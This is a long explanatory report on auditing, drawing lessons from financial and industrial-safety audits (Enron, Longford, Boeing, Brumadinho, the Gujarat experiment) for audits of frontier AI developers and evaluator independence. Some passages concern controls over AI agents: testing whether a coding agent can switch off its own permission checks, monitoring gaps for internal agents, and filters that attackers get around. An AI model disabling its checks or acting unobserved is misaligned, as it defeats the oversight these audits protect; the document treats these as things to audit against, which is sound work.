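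Each finding would expire when any of the assumptions the auditors stated with it stopped being true. Suppose an auditor confirms that a coding agent cannot switch off its own permission checks, and the report lists the model version, settings and products covered. The finding still holds if the developer redesigns the welcome screen. If the developer replaces the model, the finding lapses until someone repeats the test. Even with the same model, the finding should lapse if the developer lets the agent launch other agents, because the auditor never tested whether those agents could switch off the checks.

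It is difficult to decide which changes to a system should cancel an audit finding. If every change does, a system that changes weekly will hardly ever have a valid audit, but if only large changes do, the developer has a reason to describe its changes as small. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed threshold for this, whereas accountants have conventions about materiality. Even in aviation, which has detailed rules, Boeing updated and deployed the 737 MAX's control software without adequate review, according to accident analyses that Davis and colleagues cite.

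Fixed triggers also let the company anticipate a review, so auditors would need to make some checks at times it cannot predict. Continuous monitoring has a similar weakness if its data come from the developer's own computers, because the developer could alter them. Auditors would have to test whether anyone had done so, as the PCAOB requires financial auditors to do for electronic documents they receive through the company.

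Some of those records may not last until the auditor arrives. ISA 500 notes that a company may overwrite or delete electronic information after a set period, and that auditors may have to ask it to keep what they will need. An AI developer may delete logs after a few weeks to save space or protect its users' privacy. An auditor who wants to check in December how a model behaved in June has to agree with the developer in advance on which logs to keep.

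## Checking a company's internal controls

An auditor who reads June's records in December needs to know whether the company kept them properly in June. Auditors therefore check a company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent and catch its own errors, as well as its figures. One common control is requiring two people to approve every large payment.

Correct figures are weak evidence of good controls. Suppose the bicycle maker lets one cashier pay any invoice alone, and the cashier is honest. An auditor who tests the payments will find nothing wrong, but no control would stop the next cashier from stealing. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts.

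Checking internal controls matters even more in safety audits than in financial ones, because accidents are rare. If a chemical plant has run for 30 years without an explosion, its record shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of one is below about 10%. To learn more, an auditor has to look at the valves, the alarms and the people who operate them.

Good controls also reduce the auditor's work. In the receivables example, the auditor accepted an audit risk of 5% and put inherent risk at 80%. If the company's controls caught nothing, the auditor would have to check 111 balances. If tests of the controls showed that they missed only 20% of errors, 47 balances would be enough. The PCAOB still requires some direct testing of every important claim in the accounts, however good the controls are.

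### Section 404 and the COSO framework

Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires managers of a listed company to assess its controls over financial reporting every year and publish their conclusion. It also requires the outside auditor to give a separate opinion on those controls. In 2010 Congress exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor requirement, so their investors have only the managers' assessment. Other sections of the Act require executives to certify the company's reports personally.

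The PCAOB requires a company's managers and auditors to use the same framework for judging controls. Most American companies use one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance associations. COSO published the framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. The framework divides internal control into five components, which also apply to a chemical plant.

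| COSO component | At the bicycle maker | At a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Directors insist on accurate accounts, even in a bad year | Managers let operators stop the process without fear of punishment |
| Risk assessment | Finance staff work out how someone could steal money or record it wrongly | Engineers work out how a vessel could burst |
| Control activities | Two people approve each large payment | A supervisor approves any welding near flammable liquids |
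| Information and communication | Approvers can see the order and the delivery note | The night shift learns which valves the day shift closed |
| Monitoring | Internal auditors check a sample of approvals | A safety manager compares permits with the work going on |

A large company may have thousands of controls, and the auditor doesn't test them all. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors start with the accounts as a whole and the controls that affect the entire company, such as the board's oversight. They then work down to the accounts most likely to contain a material error and test the controls that matter for those accounts.

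### Two signatures on a payment

Suppose the bicycle maker requires two approvals for any payment above $50,000. The purchasing manager confirms that the invoice matches the order and the delivery note. The finance manager confirms that the supplier is genuine and that the bank details are correct.

The auditor usually begins with a walkthrough, which means following one transaction from start to finish, using the same documents and software as the staff. For an $82,000 payment for aluminium tubing, the auditor reads the order, the delivery note and the invoice, watches the approvals appear on the screen, and finds the payment in the bank records and the ledger. The auditor also asks questions that go beyond this payment, such as what happens when the purchasing manager is on holiday and whether anyone can change an invoice after the first approval.

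These answers help the auditor judge the control's design. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch a material error when competent people operate it as prescribed. In this case, the finance manager can change a supplier's bank details after both approvals. The manager could send the $82,000 to a personal account, and the ledger would show the supplier as paid even though the company still owed it the money. More careful signing wouldn't help, because the flaw is in the design.

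If the company fixes the software, the auditor still has to test operating effectiveness, meaning whether people carry out the control as designed and have the authority and competence to do it well. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily give, from least to most: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again.

To inspect documents, the auditor might pick 60 of the year's 4,000 large payments and look for both approvals. If none is missing, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all large payments lack one. If one is missing, the upper limit rises to nearly 8%. That may still be acceptable, since a control can lapse occasionally and still count as effective.

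The auditor then repeats the purchasing manager's check on the same 60 payments and finds three invoices that charge for more tubing than the supplier delivered. Both managers had approved all three. The auditor's earlier inspection confirmed that the managers had signed but could not show whether they had checked the invoices.

A control can pass every test and still fail to prevent fraud. If two managers must sign each payment, they can agree to steal together, or a chief executive can order both to sign. Auditors therefore also examine the controls that restrain senior managers.

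### From deficiency to material weakness

Auditors grade the control failures they find by how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be. The threshold for a material error might be $7 million.

| Grade | Meaning | Example at the bicycle maker | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control is missing, badly designed or badly operated, so staff may not prevent or catch an error in time | Staff sometimes skip the second approval, but a director reviews those payments a week later | Managers |
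| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee the company's reporting | At one factory that pays out $4 million a year, the finance manager can change bank details after approval | Managers and the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error | The finance manager can do this for all $300 million of the company's payments, and nobody else checks where the money went | Managers, the audit committee and investors |

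Under the PCAOB's rules, the severity of a deficiency depends on the errors the controls could allow, whether or not any has happened, so a deficiency can be severe even if the finance manager has stolen nothing. Another control can make up for a weak one, but only if it is precise enough. If $7 million is material, a monthly review of differences above $10 million would not be. Several smaller deficiencies that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness.

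An auditor who finds even one material weakness must give an adverse opinion, which states publicly that the company's controls are not effective. The accounts may still be correct, and the auditor may approve them after extra testing. Auditors do not have to search for lesser deficiencies, so they are not allowed to report that they found none.

The opinion on controls applies to one date, usually the last day of the company's financial year. If the bicycle maker had no working payment control until September, then introduced one that the auditor had time to test, it could receive a clean opinion in December. This suits investors reasonably well, because the auditor tests the whole year's accounts separately. A similar opinion about a chemical plant would not cover the risks its workers faced between January and September.

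### A permit to work

A safety management system is the set of responsibilities, procedures and checks a company uses to find and control hazards. ISO 45001 is the main international standard for such systems. In the United States, the process safety rule requires many of the same elements at plants with dangerous chemicals.

According to *Internal audit*, a chapter in a 2025 textbook from Victoria University of Wellington, auditors of a safety management system should examine whether it meets the organisation's own requirements and those of any standard it follows, and whether staff carry it out effectively. Accountants make a similar distinction between the design of controls and their operation. But a safety auditor may be much less independent. A company can declare for itself that it conforms to ISO 45001, ask its customers or another outside party to confirm it, or get a certificate.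 Section 404 requires larger listed companies to have an outside auditor assess their controls over financial reporting.

The nearest equivalent of two signatures on a payment is a permit to work. Suppose a contractor needs to weld a bracket near a solvent tank. Before the work starts, the area supervisor closes off the pipes, tests the air for flammable gas, has combustible material moved away and posts someone to watch for fire. The supervisor and the contractor then sign a permit that lasts for one shift.

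To judge the control's design, the auditor might ask whether the welder needs another gas test after lunch, since a leak could start during the break. To test whether the control works in practice, the auditor could read 30 permits, then visit a welding job and measure the gas again. The auditor should also look for welding done without a permit, which might turn up in a contractor's invoices or on a walk round the site.

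The auditor may not find many old permits, because the US rule requires an employer to keep a permit for welding and similar hot work only until the job is finished. A company that wants an auditor to test a whole year's permits has to keep them longer than the rule requires.

Auditors who certify safety management systems commonly grade failures as minor or major nonconformities. A company generally has to correct a major nonconformity before it gets a certificate, but workers and neighbours may never hear about it. A major nonconformity also does not need to involve a serious danger. A closer equivalent of a material weakness would be a reasonable possibility that a plant's controls will fail to prevent a death.

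### Paperwork and the hazard

An auditor with two days at a plant can read many permits but watch very little welding. Critics argue that safety auditors end up checking documents instead of examining the danger.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae looked for evidence of this in *Audit masquerade* (2024), a study of safety audits and the corrective actions that followed. They used internal audit reports from one large, complex organisation, Ben Hutchinson told Kell in an interview, *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*. The auditors were very good at establishing whether a plan existed and whether someone had signed it recently, but they almost never examined the source of harm itself, even in audits meant to cover the most serious risks. Where vehicles could crush workers, for example, they examined the vehicle management plan instead of how people and machines moved around the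 site. The auditors' recommendations were often superficial.

Evidence from a single organisation cannot show how common this is. Hutchinson also went through thousands of accident investigations from around the world and found only 58 reports that directly discussed audits. He drew no firm conclusion from the other investigations, since audits may have been irrelevant or the investigators may not have thought to ask about them.

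Documents can do harm if they make managers feel safe. Hutchinson's example is the ventilation plan at Pike River, a New Zealand coal mine where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The plan addressed the danger of gas and followed good international practice on paper, but it could not work in reality. Kell, who used to run a construction company, remembered a building site where the staff proudly showed him their safety folders while the edge of a raised deck outside had no handrail.

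Hutchinson later interviewed auditors, who complained that companies staged the audit visits. Some companies chose what the auditor would see, and at some sites work had stopped for the day of the visit. An auditor at an idle site can still read the permits but cannot see whether anyone follows them.

Blewett and O'Keeffe, in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), described related failures in audits of safety management systems. Companies produced paperwork just for the audit and pursued a good score instead of a safe workplace. Workers took too little part, the criteria were confused, and some auditors lacked independence or skill. Blewett and O'Keeffe concluded that auditing had become a ritual and that companies should at least treat it with caution.

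Financial auditors face the same problem with the two approvals on the bicycle maker's invoices, but they also test the accounts that the controls are supposed to protect. If both managers sign without reading, the errors may still turn up in the stock count or in letters from suppliers. A safety auditor who reads only permits has no second check, so a mistake may go unnoticed until it causes a fire.

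### Longford and Texas City

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. After a pump that circulated warm oil stopped, a heat exchanger became so cold that its steel turned brittle. The exchanger burst when operators sent warm oil through it again. Much of the state of Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks.

Esso had an elaborate safety management system from its parent company, Exxon. About six months before the explosion, an Exxon team had audited the system and reported favourably. Yet Esso had planned a detailed hazard study of that part of the plant for 1995 and never carried it out. The operators did not understand how dangerous the cold metal was.

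Longford is a standard example of auditors approving a safety system but missing a major hazard. They could have found the problem without understanding brittle steel, because a list of the plant's units and the date of each one's hazard study would have shown that a study was missing. Better document checks could have helped, as long as the auditors chose documents relevant to a major hazard.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found that audits, surveys and studies had repeatedly identified deep safety problems at BP's Texas City refinery before the explosion there on 23 March 2005. BP's managers had typically done too little about these problems, and too late. They had also taken comfort from a low rate of personal injuries, which was a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. On the day of the accident, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower,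 and flammable liquid escaped through a vent and caught fire. Fifteen people died, all in or near temporary office trailers close to the unit, and about 180 were injured.

Even well-run plants leave some findings open. H2Tools, a website about hydrogen safety, describes a company that had an audit scheduled during negotiations for its sale. Some people recommended postponing the audit, but the company went ahead. The auditors judged the safety management system to be in fairly good shape and made 35 findings, which was not unusually many. One review of a hazard analysis was several months overdue, and the company had not completed three corrective actions from the previous audit.

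The count of 35 is a poor measure of danger. Thirty-two of the findings could be spelling mistakes in procedures while one of the unfinished actions concerned a relief valve. Financial auditors address this problem by grading each deficiency and requiring the worst to be disclosed publicly. At Texas City, there was no equivalent public audit opinion to alert outsiders.

### When system audits work

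The British Safety Council's *Health and safety auditing* argues that regular audits give managers data they can use to set goals and follow progress, and that many audit recommendations also make work more efficient. The council sells safety audits, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point about data is reasonable, since a company can't know how often staff ignore its permits if it never checks.

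Hutchinson also believes that audits do more good than harm, despite his criticisms of them. He suggests asking a company's directors what they think its audits do. They are probably right if they say the auditors check compliance with the company's documents, but if they say the auditors test whether critical safety systems work, somebody needs to find out whether that is true.

The case for auditing controls is strongest when the auditor tests a control that acts directly on a serious hazard. For example, an auditor who measures the gas beside a welder learns whether it is a danger that day. Auditing the system can also expose problems that an inspector looking at equipment would miss. An inspector may find one jammed relief valve and have it replaced, while an auditor may discover that the company has no schedule for testing its valves.

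Audits do little good if the company ignores them. The US process safety rule requires employers to document their repairs, and the next auditor can inspect the repairs as well as the paperwork. Auditors can also make it harder for companies to look compliant only during the audit. The PCAOB tells financial auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them, and safety auditors could do the same. Researchers have used trials of inspection and certification to study whether such audits reduce injuries.

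### Internal audit at AI companies

An AI developer also has controls, such as filters that block dangerous requests, software that watches AI agents, and rules about who can approve a new model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal auditors could check these controls. The auditors would report directly to the board and stay separate from the teams that build and release models. They would also help developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice meet its requirement to make someone responsible for assuring the board that severe risks are managed adequately.

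Their proposal divides the work into three scopes.

| Scope | What the auditors check | What they could miss if they checked nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, refusals and the filters that block harmful answers | Theft of the model's weights, and whether anyone would respond if a filter failed |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, security and the response to incidents | How often attackers get past the model's own safeguards, and whether the company should have released it |
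| Governance | Who approves releases, what they know and whether the board can intervene | Whether the technical safeguards work |

A developer could pass an audit of its model, the surrounding system or its governance and still be dangerous. Suppose its filter misses 2% of requests for help with biological weapons. Auditors of the model could measure that rate. Auditors of the surrounding system could find out whether staff notice the requests that get through and suspend the accounts. Auditors of governance could ask whether the executive who approved the release knew the rate.

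Gomez and colleagues use the credit-reporting company Equifax to show why checking governance alone is not enough. Equifax had listed its risks and written policies for handling incidents, but it failed to fix known security flaws, and attackers exploited them in 2017. This is the same problem as the unread invoices. But checking governance is the cheapest and least disruptive of the three, so a company under pressure may be tempted to stop there.

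A shortcut that auditors use for automated financial controls may not work for AI. If a program checks every payment the same way, the PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test as long as the program hasn't changed and the company has good controls over changes and access. An AI filter can get worse even if its code doesn't change, because attackers keep inventing new ways around it. Gomez and colleagues, like Brundage and colleagues, would therefore check models more often than governance.

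They also favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists for technical work. The company could then limit who sees its most sensitive information. However, internal auditors who recently worked on safety might have to judge controls they had helped to design, so the company would need to bar them from auditing those controls for a time.

### Certificates, tests and understanding

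Many technology companies already have accountants examine their controls. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, matters such as privacy and availability. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, while a type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. A customer who sees only "SOC 2" on a website can't tell which type of report the company has.

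The AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, have created a service that pairs a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of agents. AIUC also has its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. Pairing the examination with tests makes sense because an accountant can check that a company restricts what its agent may do, and a tester can then try to make the agent break those restrictions. A safety auditor does much the same when checking a permit and then measuring the gas. But an agent that passes may run on another company's model, and the tests would not show whether that company had trained or guarded the model safely.

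Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI, that cover model development as well as products. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), audits under that standard check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building. Such audits can miss an engineer who approves code without understanding it, much like a manager who signs an invoice without reading it. This omission is becoming more serious because AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the companies.

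Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the team responsible for it. The team would have to explain the research's design and behaviour without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, work on it would stop until somebody could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

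In accounting terms, this would test whether the person operating a control is competent to do so, which the PCAOB already requires auditors to consider. It would not prove that the research was safe, because people can understand a design thoroughly and still overlook a hazard. Bodkin and colleagues also do not expect researchers to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field understands.

Developers increasingly use software to monitor the AI agents that do this work, so auditors have to test that software too. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. An accountant grading such a gap would ask what an agent could have done unobserved, even if no agent had done any harm. AI auditors have no agreed scale for rating how serious that is, so one might call the gap a minor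 deficiency and another a reason to stop using the agents.

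## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Without an agreed scale, an auditor has to use judgment to grade a gap in a company's monitoring, and the company has a strong interest in the grade. In most financial audits and many safety audits, the company also chooses and pays the auditor. Accountants use the term "independence" for freedom from this kind of influence. An auditor can lose independence in several ways, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others.

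### How the client can influence the auditor

Suppose the bicycle maker pays its audit firm $2 million a year, and the firm finds that the company has overstated its inventory by $8 million, a material amount. The managers want the auditor to accept the figure.

- **Fear of losing the client.** The managers can hire another firm next year. A large firm would hardly notice, but the partner in charge might have only three big clients.
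- **Side business.** The same firm may earn another $3 million advising the company on tax and software. The managers can cancel that work quietly, while investors would notice if they dismissed the auditor.
- **Reviewing one's own work.** If the firm's consultants designed the stock system that produced the error, an auditor who reports it is criticising colleagues.
- **Familiarity.** After ten years the auditors know the finance staff well. They may trust them too much, or hope to work for the company one day.
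- **Shopping for a lenient auditor.** The managers can ask several firms how they would treat the $8 million and hire one that accepts it. If each of five firms has a 20% chance of accepting, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. No auditor has to give in to pressure for this to work.

American listed companies that change auditors must disclose recent disagreements over accounting, and the departing firm must state whether it agrees with the company's description of them. This makes shopping for a favorable audit opinion riskier, though managers can still ask firms informally for their views.

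The problem may be smaller than it looks. Investors value an auditor's opinion only if they trust it, so a firm that gives a favorable opinion to keep one client's fees puts all its other clients' fees at risk. Linda DeAngelo concluded in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that large firms should be harder to influence because they have more clients to lose.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Investors could see these figures because the SEC had just begun to require companies to publish them.

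All of this was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. By DeAngelo's argument, Andersen should have been willing to lose Enron to protect the rest. But the partner who ran the audit in Houston had built his career on that one client. In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron. They knew its accounting was aggressive, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. Carl Bass, a technical expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

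Andersen had other ties to Enron. It had taken over much of the company's internal audit work in the 1990s, so it was partly relying on checks its own staff had done. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen, and Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's building.

In November 2001, Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million. It went bankrupt the next month. Many of Andersen's clients left, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies. Andersen lost clients because its reputation was damaged, as DeAngelo's argument predicts, but the threat of losing them had not been enough to change the partners' decision in February 2001.

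The $25 million audit fee alone would have given Andersen a reason to keep Enron as a client. The consulting fees, which many people blamed, may well have mattered too.

### What Congress changed

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act has a rule for most of these ties.

| Source of pressure | At Enron | Rule under the Act | What the rule leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing the client | Fees that could reach $100 million a year | An audit committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the auditor | The money still comes from the company |
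| Side business | $27 million of other work | Audit firms may not sell their audit clients services such as valuation, legal work or investment banking | With the committee's approval, they may still sell others, including tax advice |
| Reviewing one's own work | Andersen did internal audit work | Audit firms may not do a client's bookkeeping, design its financial systems or take over its internal audit | Auditors may still defend what they approved in earlier years |
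| Familiarity | A former Andersen accountant ran Enron's accounting | The lead partner leaves the audit after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client | The firm itself can stay indefinitely |

The audit committee matters most, because it takes the choice of auditor away from the managers whose figures are being audited. Its members should want to know about an $8 million error, since they may face lawsuits if it comes out later. But they are also directors of the company and may not want a scandal.

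Rotating the partner only partly addresses familiarity, since the new partner inherits the firm's earlier opinions and its interest in the fee. KPMG and its predecessors audited General Electric for more than a century. In 2014 the European Union required listed companies to change audit firms, usually after ten years, although countries may allow longer if the company invites competing bids. A new firm has no old loyalties but takes time to learn the business, so it may miss things its predecessor would have caught. The United States considered requiring firm rotation but did not adopt it.

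### Boeing staff who certified Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these employees and they reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification organisation under FAA supervision, and Boeing's managers chose its members. By November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

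That month Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures come from the U.S. House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft's two fatal crashes.

The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when flight-control software called MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot called the result catastrophic. MCAS later contributed to both crashes. At least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

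The survey does not prove that pressure caused the crashes, and the four may have had other reasons for not reporting the test. But a Boeing engineer who displeases Boeing has more to lose than an accounting firm that displeases one of its hundreds of clients.

The FAA had a good reason to delegate, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than any official could. Congress kept the system after the crashes. In 2020, it required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf and banned companies from interfering with them, but Boeing still pays their salaries.

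### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil, and the mud killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, to assess the dam. TÜV SÜD had declared it stable in 2018.

A dam's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0 the dam is about to fail. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 for a case in which the wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale turned to TÜV SÜD after another consultancy, Potamos, calculated a similarly low figure and would not certify the dam.

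Investigators also obtained emails from May 2018 in which TÜV SÜD's engineers discussed the low result. One doubted that the firm could sign, and another expected Vale to pressure them, as usual. The engineers later argued that a lower minimum was acceptable, and signed. Experts who studied the collapse concluded that the waste had lost its strength in this way.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and maintains that its declaration followed Brazilian rules. Those rules gave engineers considerable discretion over the minimum safety factor in this case, which left room for the client's influence. If the law had required 1.3, TÜV SÜD would have had to falsify the calculation to approve the dam. Without that requirement, the engineers only had to find a reason to accept 1.09.

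### The Gujarat experiment

The Enron, Boeing and Brumadinho cases are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often a paying client corrupts an audit or whether a different system would do better. An experiment in India addressed both questions.

The state of Gujarat requires yearly environmental audits of its most polluting plants. Each plant used to choose and pay a licensed private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test another arrangement on 473 plants. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they describe how they randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

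1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers soon revisited a random 20% of the sites where auditors had taken readings, and measured the pollution again. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Back-checks found that 59% did, so auditors had wrongly cleared at least 52 of every 100 plants. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many of them had picked numbers that would pass.

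Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not. A separate survey after the experiment found that the plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution follows a bell curve, a change of that size would move a plant from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. The fall came mainly from the plants that had polluted most, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

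Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully on the plants the researchers had assigned them than on the plants that paid them. This is strong evidence that incentives caused the false reports, since the same people could measure correctly with the same instruments when they had reason to.

The experiment only partly supports the idea that changing who pays is enough. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. An auditor on a flat fee with no back-checks might not have visited the plant at all. The old system was very bad, and a country whose auditors already report honestly most of the time has less to gain. The regulator could also close the worst plants, so their owners had a reason to act on an honest report. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

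Back-checks also require a measurement that someone else can repeat. A second engineer can take another reading from the same chimney. In AI, a second evaluator could rerun a fifth of a developer's refusal tests and compare the refusal rates. But a second opinion on whether catastrophic risk is "low" would show only whether two experts agreed.

### Who else could choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to urgently explore how AI auditors could depend less on the companies they audit. In an appendix, they discuss the risks of "auditee pays" models and possible alternatives. In the meantime, they propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and that people wait before moving between industry and audit roles.

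The party that chooses the auditor doesn't have to be the one that pays. A regulator can assign the auditor and require the company to pay, or a fund can pay an auditor the company chose.

**A regulator assigns the auditor.** This removes most of the auditor's fear of losing the client and prevents the client from shopping for a lenient auditor. It works best when there are many competent auditors, as there were in Gujarat. English local councils have too few. A central body appoints auditors for nearly all of the councils, but auditors finished only about 1% of the audits of the 2022–23 accounts by the deadline. Very few organisations can examine a frontier AI model, so choosing among them at random would add little independence and might match a developer with a team that lacked the right skills. Governments also buy AI and want domestic companies to win, so an official might not choose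 the strictest auditor.

**A pooled levy pays the auditors.** Every developer contributes to a fund, and the fund pays for the audits. American listed companies already pay for the PCAOB through a similar levy. The levy would be small. At 0.05% of revenue, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $5 million a year, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect the most demanding audits to cost. But the people who run the fund need to be independent too, and companies must not be able to choose between funds. American banks pay for their supervision, and before the financial crisis they could switch supervisors by changing their legal form. The mortgage lender Countrywide did so in 2007, and its fees went to the new supervisor.

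**An insurer pays the auditor.** The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began business in 1866, the year after exploding boilers destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. It sold inspection and insurance together. Its engineers inspected each boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards, and the company spent much of its income on these inspections. It had to pay if an insured boiler exploded, so it wanted honest reports from its inspectors. After Enron, the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed a similar arrangement for financial audits. Companies would buy insurance to cover investors' losses from false accounts, and the insurer would hire the auditor.

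Boilers suited insurers because explosions were common enough for them to estimate the risk, and a policy could cover most of the damage. Insurers couldn't estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that way, and a policy wouldn't cover most of the damage. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If the policy pays out no more than $100 million, the insurer expects to lose only $100,000 a year. An audit that cost $1 million and halved the risk would save society $5 million a year but save the insurer $50,000, so the insurer would not buy it. A law could require more cover, but insurers would need enough capital to pay claims. Insurance could work better for frequent, smaller losses, such as those from AI agents that delete a customer's files. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to settle quickly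 whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies.

Several AI evaluators are nonprofits funded partly by charitable foundations, so they can refuse a developer's money and still pay their staff. But a donor may own shares in an AI company, and that conflict of interest is harder to see than a direct payment from the developer.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade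 secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit METR. The team has six members, with company equipment and desks in the office (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate.

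*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes how Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what the evaluator sees and must approve anything it publishes. In the middle tier, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can demand the removal of certain kinds of information. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, which has the same publication rights and much deeper access. The contract also separates the six people at METR who have this access from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

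Anthropic therefore has no veto over METR's conclusions, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a category it can remove. METR can tell readers how much access and information it had, so they can learn that something is missing but not what it was.

METR had already criticised Anthropic under weaker terms. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere, and found the company's own evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In October, METR agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic could have blocked the October review or cut any part of it, but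 did neither.

The clearest disagreement so far is in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews are evidence that METR does not merely flatter Anthropic. But METR has agreed with Anthropic each time on the main question, whether the risk was acceptably low, so the reviews don't show whether it would stay independent if it disagreed about that.

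Redactions have already caused a dispute. After METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the parts Anthropic had removed. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She declined to give it to the committee, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The concern about helping other developers deserves some weight, because publishing a method for faster AI research could add to the risk, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the material from a committee that could read it in private.

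### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's agreements with them are narrower than METR's agreement with Anthropic, and they differ from one another.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
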